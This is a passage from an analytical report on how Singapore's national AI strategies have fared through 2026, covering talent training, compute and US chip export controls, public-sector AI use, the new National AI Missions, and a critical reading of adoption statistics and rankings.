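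The AI Apprenticeship Programme has not grown much either. MDDI (2026) told parliament in February 2026 that it had trained over 400 people since 2018. The total was about 180 in November 2021, so the programme has since added only 50 or 60 people a year, about the same as before the planners promised to expand it. It has also fallen short of the 2019 plan for up to 500 apprentices in five years. Its quality looks better, as over 85% of graduates took AI engineering jobs across the economy and the rest joined AI Singapore. The government hasn't said how many Practitioners have come from universities and immigration.

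The number of Creators recruited is also small, as the planners expected. Nine international researchers held visiting professorships by May 2026. One of them, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich, works with Singaporean hospitals and universities on predicting hip fractures from 3D simulations. In July 2023, 27 Singapore-linked AI professionals flew home to advise on the strategy. That group has become a network of more than 200, called RAISE.SG.

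Training for Users is much larger in scale. Singapore's Ministry of Education reported in *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) that more than 105,000 people took AI courses in 2025 with support from SkillsFuture, the national adult-training scheme. There were around 1,600 such courses, so the total probably includes people trained to very different levels.

### Compute, data and the US chip rule

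Singapore's main public supercomputer for AI research is ASPIRE 2A+, at the National Supercomputing Centre. It has 320 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical peak of 21.7 petaflops, which by itself exceeds the 2019 target of 15 to 20. Researchers have used the ASPIRE machines to develop MERaLiON, model the local climate and build a tool that codes medical documents. But 320 chips is far fewer than the tens of thousands that a leading company may use to train one model. The centre is due to start deploying a successor, ASPIRE 2B, in 2026, and will combine it with cloud services and partner centres abroad.

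Commercial data centres could supply much more, but the government rations them because they need so much land and electricity. Operators must apply for capacity, and officials choose among them on economic, technical and environmental grounds. A second round of applications was under way in May 2026. The government also plans a Digital Infrastructure Act that would raise the minimum environmental standards for data centres.

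Since November 2026, many buyers in Singapore have also needed permission from Washington. The US Commerce Department announced new export controls on 16 November, which are set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Two parts of the rule matter most to Singapore:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and companies need one to transfer such chips within those countries. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.
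- Anyone supplying such chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one.

The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of a US measure of chip performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. About 760 H100 chips would reach that threshold, so a fairly small commercial data centre could exceed it. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

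The exemption lets AWS, Microsoft and Google keep equipping their Singapore data centres without the new country licence, so companies in Singapore can still rent computing power from them. The licence requirement applies to buyers without an American parent, such as the telecoms company Singtel, and apparently to the National Supercomputing Centre if it needs more US chips for ASPIRE 2B. The rule doesn't ban these sales, so it may mostly cause delay and paperwork. But it gives Singapore another reason to depend on American cloud companies while it hopes to build more capacity of its own.

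The US government is concerned that chips bought through Singapore end up in China. According to 2025 figures reported by Tham (2026) in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Companies often book a sale in Singapore and ship the goods straight to another country, so most of the gap is not evidence of smuggling. Suspicion centres on firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Megaspeed denies allegations that it passed more than US$7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

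Wong, now prime minister, expected Singapore to manage the loss of chips passing through but was more worried about local companies and data centres (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*). He offered to help American officials inspect how companies in Singapore use their chips, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

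Progress on data has taken longer to reach organisations outside government. A government test programme has supported nine real-world uses of privacy-enhancing technology in finance, healthcare and advertising. A change in the law, due to take effect in the second half of 2026, clarifies how public agencies can share data with companies and other outside bodies for public policy purposes. This could help with the problem the proposed "data concierge" was meant to solve, but the 2026 Update does not mention the concierge.

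### Places, public officers and rules

The "iconic" AI site of Action 9 began as a pilot called Lorong AI (*lorong* is Malay for "lane"). This co-working space hosted over 150 events and more than 4,000 attendees in its first year. Lorong AI opened a second site in 2026 at one-north, a research and business district. As of May 2026, the government was still planning the larger site, Kampong AI ("AI village"), an AI park in one-north where people could live as well as work.

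The public service has done more with AI than most other areas covered by the strategy. Pair, a secure chatbot for public officers, has reached over 80% of them since its launch, and more than 73,000 use it each month. Officers have also created over 31,000 custom bots for tasks such as procurement and budgeting. These figures don't measure whether the work has improved, since an officer who asks Pair one question a month counts as a user. There is better evidence of improvement from a few specialised tools. One halved the time the planning authority takes to draft conditions for land sales, and another cut the transport authority's reporting time for a system's security weaknesses from two weeks to a day. As of May 2026, the planned AI literacy course for every officer had not been completed.

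To build trust in AI, the government has kept to voluntary guidance and testing. In 2026 it extended its Model AI Governance Framework to AI agents, becoming the first government to publish such a framework. In a testing scheme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms had examined 30 real applications across 14 sectors by May 2026, and the lessons went into a starter kit for companies that want to test their own applications. The central bank has consulted on AI risk guidelines for finance, and the health authorities have updated theirs. The government has not decided whether Singapore needs a general AI law, and its position has changed little since 2023. Officials promised then to "consider" new laws, and in 2026 they were "assessing the need" for one.

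Singapore has been more active on international safety research than the 15 actions required. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 experts from 11 countries, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. It held a second meeting in May 2026 to account for newer systems, including agents. In November, Teo cited a joint call with Norway and Finland for practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents.

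### The change of course in 2026

In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council, chaired by Wong, to direct AI policy. At the same time it announced National AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, finance, connectivity (air, sea and land transport) and healthcare. These four sectors produced around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. The missions are meant to set problems important and specific enough to attract leading AI companies, which would then develop and test their products in Singapore. The ten enablers remain, but officials now want them to support the missions.

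Alongside the missions, the government is making a broader effort to get ordinary companies and workers using AI. It wants to help 10,000 enterprises over three years move from experiments to regular use, and to help 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", meaning that they know their own profession well and can use AI to change how they work. Accountants and lawyers will come first, then fields such as marketing and human resources. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (Teo, 2026), the minister told parliament that people did not need to force themselves to become masters of AI.

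This is a reasonable response to better models. When software can do more of the programming, it becomes more valuable to have an accountant who knows which parts of an audit to hand over and which mistakes to look for. The plan also sets the numerical targets for Users and companies that NAIS 2.0 lacked. But a company that the government has "supported" may be no more productive afterwards. And unless the government sets a clear test of who is bilingual, the count towards the 100,000 could grow quickly because the standard is low, as it did with the literacy courses of 2019.

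The missions return to the 2019 model in that the government is again choosing problems and then organising people to solve them. Healthcare was in the first strategy, finance was added in 2021, and the transport mission partly overlaps with the freight project. Municipal services and education have no mission of their own.

The finance missions show how the new version works. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of the central bank, announced three on 18 November: detecting financial crime, improving access to financing and making it safe for AI agents to carry out transactions. According to *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance* (Low, 2026), money from a scam can pass through several banks within minutes, so no single bank can see the whole trail. COSMIC, the central bank's information-sharing platform, already dealt with part of this problem. Gan wants banks,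 technology companies, researchers and agencies to build and test shared tools, then expand the use of those that work. This approach is very close to the deployment loop of 2019.

The 2019 projects usually specified a tool and a date, such as a chatbot for residents by 2022, while the missions specify a sector and a problem. The government has so far announced no comparable deadlines for them. The missions also depend much more on private companies than the 2019 projects did. In healthcare, the state runs the public hospitals and holds many of the records, and in finance, the regulator can bring competing banks together. Advanced manufacturing will probably be harder, because the useful data belongs to firms that compete worldwide and have little reason to share it with each other.

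## How well have the strategies worked, and who says so?

Neither strategy set a target for the share of companies using AI, but the government does measure it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the results each year, split by size of firm:

| Firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Larger | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |

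Larger firms were about ten times as likely as smaller ones to use AI in 2023 and three times as likely in 2025, but the gap in percentage points grew from 40 to 47. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from IMDA's *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025* (2025). IMDA released the 2025 figures on 5 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). Siew (2025), in *Amid worries of a bubble, Singapore grows AI adoption*, called the 2024 adoption rate for small firms "still-modest". More than three-quarters of small firms still did not use AI in 2025.

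### What counts as using AI

IMDA counts a firm as an AI adopter if it uses, however rarely, any tool that does work normally requiring human intelligence, including AI features inside other software. A shopkeeper who drafts advertisements in ChatGPT counts the same as a bank that has built its own fraud detector. The shopkeeper is probably closer to the typical case. IMDA found that firms with 100 employees or fewer drove most of the 2024 rise in adoption among small and medium-sized firms, and that most of them used off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

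IMDA also commissioned a survey of about 500 AI-using firms in mid-2025, which gives some idea of how extensively firms use AI. Of these, 84% used off-the-shelf generative tools and 44% had customised or in-house systems. Small and medium-sized firms used AI in three business functions on average, and larger ones in five. The 44% figure is surprisingly high if most adopters are small firms trying out chatbots, so the sample may have over-represented more advanced users.

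Other surveys give very different numbers. *Adoption is not capability* (Sopri, 2026) cites a study of 1,500 firms, commissioned by Amazon Web Services, in which three-quarters of small and medium-sized financial firms said they used AI. IMDA's rate for the whole financial sector was 22.6% in 2024. Growth since then could explain some of the difference, but more of it probably comes from how each survey chose its firms and worded its questions. Sopri also reports a more useful finding, that in 60% of firms the AI work would stall or stop if one person left. IMDA's adoption rate counts those firms together with ones where AI is part of the routine.

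It also can't show how long a firm has kept using AI. PwC's *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore* describes clients who start with optimism, then run into technical problems and competing priorities, and end up with fragmented projects that are hard to expand. PwC sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to emphasise it, but the account is plausible for firms with few technical staff.

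Workers have taken up AI more than their employers have. According to IMDA, 86% of workers used AI at work in 2026, up from 78% in 2025. IMDA's own 2025 report gave a figure of 73.8% for that year, so the two editions may not be strictly comparable. In a Microsoft survey, 66% of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, compared with 58% worldwide. Only 24% thought their company's leaders were clearly aligned on AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). The global average was similar, at 26%.

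### Whether the use is paying off

Most of the evidence on benefits comes from surveys of users. In IMDA's 2026 survey, 72.9% of workers named productivity as a benefit of AI (AsiaOne, *Singapore's digital economy grows by $7.6b in 2025*, 2026). Meta found that 82% of small businesses using AI reported a positive effect on productivity over the past year (Chakraborty, *Small businesses in Singapore need more guidance to gain AI benefits*, 2026). These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the size of the gains, and people may credit AI with improvements that had other causes.

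Small and medium-sized firms that adopted AI-enabled software with a government grant reported an average cost saving of 52%. This is the most striking figure, but it deserves the least weight because the firms declared the savings themselves and had applied for public money to buy the software.

IMDA publishes one economic estimate that depends less on opinion, which measures the value that companies outside the information and communications sector get from all their investment in digital technology. Before adjusting for inflation, that value rose 3.6% in 2025, to S$97 billion, after rising 12.2% in 2024. Growth therefore slowed in a year when the share of small firms using AI rose by more than half. These figures don't yet show a large economic gain from AI, but one could be hidden, because the estimate also covers everything from accounting software to online shops, or still to come,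 because the benefits of a new technology can take years to appear.

### How much credit the strategies deserve

The timing makes it unlikely that NAIS 2.0 caused much of the jump in 2024. Its main funding came only in February 2024, so few of its new programmes could have reached many small firms by December. Meanwhile, any firm with an internet connection could try ChatGPT without government help.

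The Singapore Government says in the 2026 Update that two programmes supported the rise in adoption. SMEs Go Digital helps small firms choose and adopt digital tools. Company Training Committees bring employers and workers together to plan training and business changes, and the national trade union body now has more than 3,800 of them. Both programmes may well have helped, but the government was already running them before NAIS 2.0, so they are better evidence for its long-standing promotion of technology than for the 2023 plan.

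A fairer test compares Singapore with places that had access to the same technology but different policies. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, which allows a rough comparison. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population.

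| Period | Singapore | United Arab Emirates | Global North | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 22.9% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 60.9% | 64.0% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 64.3% | 73.3% | 28.8% | 18.8% |
| Change, in points | +5.7 | +13.9 | +5.9 | +3.7 |

The first figures for the two leaders come from Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*, and the rest of the 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026). The latest figures come from the Thai news site RYT9's report on Microsoft's index (2026).

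Over about a year, AI use in Singapore rose by almost exactly as many points as in the Global North, Microsoft's term for the mostly richer countries. If NAIS 2.0 were strongly speeding up adoption, Singapore should have gained more. The United Arab Emirates started from nearly the same level and gained more than twice as much, which weakens the possible defence that new users are harder to find once most people have tried AI.

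This measure is still crude. It counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe as a user, so it would miss a programme that helped a few thousand factories use AI well. It also comes too early to judge anything the government started in 2026.

Singapore's level of AI use is much more impressive than its recent growth. Its rate is more than three times the world average and about double the United States' rate of 31.3% in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The 2019 strategy and the decades of computerisation before it may explain part of that lead. But Singapore is also a rich, well-connected city, and Microsoft compares it with whole countries, many with large rural populations. Comparing it with other rich cities would be more informative, and comparing firms that received government support with similar firms that did not would be better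 still.

### What the rankings measure

Singapore ranks second in Microsoft's index, third in Tortoise Media's and seventh in the one from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. A government can improve its place in the Oxford index by publishing a plan, but not in Microsoft's, which gives no points for policy.

In the 2025 edition of their index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on how far each government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators under six headings. One heading, policy capacity, covers whether a government can carry out AI policies that follow a clear national vision, commit resources and cooperate with other countries. A published strategy therefore gives a country an advantage regardless of what the strategy has achieved. The older method rewarded strategies even more directly, because one indicator was whether a country had a national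 AI strategy or was preparing one, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

This makes the Oxford ranking weak evidence that Singapore's strategies work. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* says that high-scoring countries tend to have clear national AI strategies, but that pattern is partly a result of how the index is designed.

Singapore's exact rank in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index means little. In December 2025 China ranked sixth and Singapore seventh, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025). Oxford Insights replaced that version a month later, and China dropped to eighth while Singapore stayed seventh. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable. Singapore scored 84.25 in 2024, the highest in East Asia according to Databoks' *Singapore the Most AI Ready East Asian Nation*,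 but that edition had a narrower focus on AI in public services.

The separate scores are more useful than the rank. In the 2025 edition, Singapore scored highest on public-sector adoption, at 92.5 out of 100, and lowest on development and diffusion, at about 64. The latter covers the strength of the AI industry and the supply of skilled people. These scores fit the other evidence that Singapore's public agencies have adopted AI faster than most of its companies. A director of AI Singapore sits on the index's advisory council, though nothing suggests that this affected the scores.

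The Tortoise index combines measures of investment, innovation and implementation. The government reports that Singapore came third in 2025 both overall and for research, a category based on the quantity and quality of AI papers, technical advances and the strength of universities. This is decent evidence that Singapore is good at AI research. It is less clear that the strategies are the reason, because the planners were already proud of the country's research record in 2019.

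Companies that sell AI also produce rankings. Salesforce, a software company, announced in *Singapore Ranks Second Globally in AI Readiness* (2025) that its own index "underscores the success" of Singapore's national AI strategy. The same sentence promotes Agentforce, the company's product for building AI agents.

### The favourable case

Supporters of the strategies credit the government with starting early and carrying on. "We moved early on this," Simon Chesterman, a vice-provost at the National University of Singapore, says in VnExpress' *World's 2nd richest country Singapore tops global AI readiness ranking*, adding that many countries are still on their first AI strategy. An early start is an advantage when it produces working systems, as it did in Singapore's clinics and schools, but the number of strategies is not much of an achievement in itself.

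In *Singapore AI* (2026), the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, praises the move from flagship projects to AI across the whole economy. It also credits programmes for workers and small firms with helping to make Singapore one of the world's most "AI-fluent" nations. That description is accurate if "AI-fluent" means that AI is widely used, but for the reasons above, the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that the programmes helped bring this about.

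Coordination is probably the better argument for the strategies. Singapore's government can bring agencies, companies and researchers together quickly, and it has attracted several leading AI laboratories and many corporate AI teams. Its public service also uses AI on a scale that few would have expected in 2019. A government can influence these things much more directly than it can influence whether a shopkeeper uses ChatGPT.

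### Pilots, grants and economic value

Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee, writing in The Straits Times, are among the more direct critics. In *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026), they say that the country has no shortage of strategies, funding schemes or research programmes. They judge these by their effect on how companies and agencies work. They argue that pilot projects show effort but not economic value, and that the government should turn grants into "measurable adoption" and its national missions into systems in daily use.

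They wrote after a conference in Beijing, where they were struck by how much AI was going into factories, transport and hospitals. A trade conference is a poor place to learn whether such systems pay for themselves, so their comparison with China is weak evidence. They also understate the progress of the public sector, which has put several tools into full service. They are largely right about companies but, if anything, ask for too little, because Singapore already measures adoption, and adoption is not the same as economic value.

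The government's reporting still relies heavily on counts of firms and projects. By April 2026, more than 1,200 enterprises had benefited from its support for generative AI, with close to 300 projects committed, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint*. Officials have also started to look at results. IMDA and the Singapore Business Federation created awards for small firms that achieve measurable business outcomes with AI. The awards may identify good examples for other firms to copy, but they won't show how the average firm is doing, since only successful firms will win.

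In February 2026 Louis Chua, an opposition member of Parliament, also asked about "adoption and active usage" of AI among small firms, multinationals and individuals. MDDI (2026) referred him to IMDA's annual report, which answers only part of the question. The report separates firms by size rather than by whether they are multinational, and its headline rate for firms doesn't distinguish active use from occasional use.

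The government comes close to conceding the critics' main point in the 2026 Update. It writes that most businesses and workers adopting AI "remain in the experimentation phase" and that few have seen returns across a whole enterprise. The passage describes the world as a whole and relies on a McKinsey survey, but the government evidently thinks Singapore has the problem too, since its programme for 10,000 enterprises is meant to get them past that phase. It also warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a few firms and workers pull ahead while the rest struggle.

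The Economic Strategy Review, a set of committees advising on Singapore's economic plans, addressed the same divide in June 2026. Its final report advised Singapore to become a hub for developing and deploying AI solutions rather than compete to build the largest models or data centres, according to Xinhua's *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions* (2026). The committees had separate advice for each end of the economy:

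- Leading companies should get support for large-scale transformation as "Champions of AI", so that others in their industry can follow their example.
- Trade associations should pool resources and develop shared tools for small firms, which often lack the money and skills to do this alone.

The first idea depends on whether small firms can copy large ones, which is doubtful when a large firm has its own engineers. The second looks more promising because it addresses the cost directly. CNA's *Johnson Poh on AI adoption among SMEs* (2026) reports that in October the government announced three programmes with up to 12,000 places to help smaller businesses organise their data, automate everyday work and test AI tools.

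### Jobs, foreign suppliers and rules

Workers in Singapore are taking up AI faster than their peers abroad, but they have also become more anxious. In a PwC survey reported in *Singapore workers embrace AI faster than global peers* (Oh, 2026), 69% were confident about their job security over the next year, down from 84% in 2024, while confidence worldwide held steady. AI may not be the cause, since workers in a small trading economy have other reasons to worry, but the fall is a bad sign for a strategy that aimed for people to use AI "with confidence".

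The government has responded mostly with training and help with changing jobs. It is merging its two main agencies for skills and employment, and will pay for companies to redesign jobs around AI. People who take selected AI courses will get six months' free use of premium tools. A new council of government, unions and employers will give extra support to the workers most at risk. These measures should help people whose jobs change, but they offer less to those who lose their jobs unless there is enough new work to move into.

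Concern about reliance on foreign suppliers is harder to answer. The products that IMDA names as driving adoption among small firms are nearly all American, and the Economic Strategy Review's advice would leave developing the largest models to others. Prime Minister Wong promised in August 2026 that Singapore would use new technology "on our own terms". Azil and Yap (2026), in *How Singapore can run the global AI race on its own terms*, interpret this as a call to compete on something other than size. But a country has limited control over the terms when a few foreign companies supply the models. Teo acknowledges in the 2026 Update that questions of sovereignty often have no clear answers.

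Much of the evidence that Singapore is doing well comes from companies that sell AI products or services. Microsoft, AWS, Meta and Salesforce have all commissioned or published favourable figures. Google and the state investor Temasek, working with the consultancy Bain, reported that about seven in ten of Singapore's working population use AI, according to CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026). That figure is close to Microsoft's, so the high level of use is probably genuine, but there is no similar independent check on the claims about productivity.

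The government may be moving towards regulation. Wong said in his August speech that new rules were needed for AI, and The Business Times reported that shared rules for deploying AI agents were "on the table". Mandatory rules would break with the voluntary approach of both strategies.
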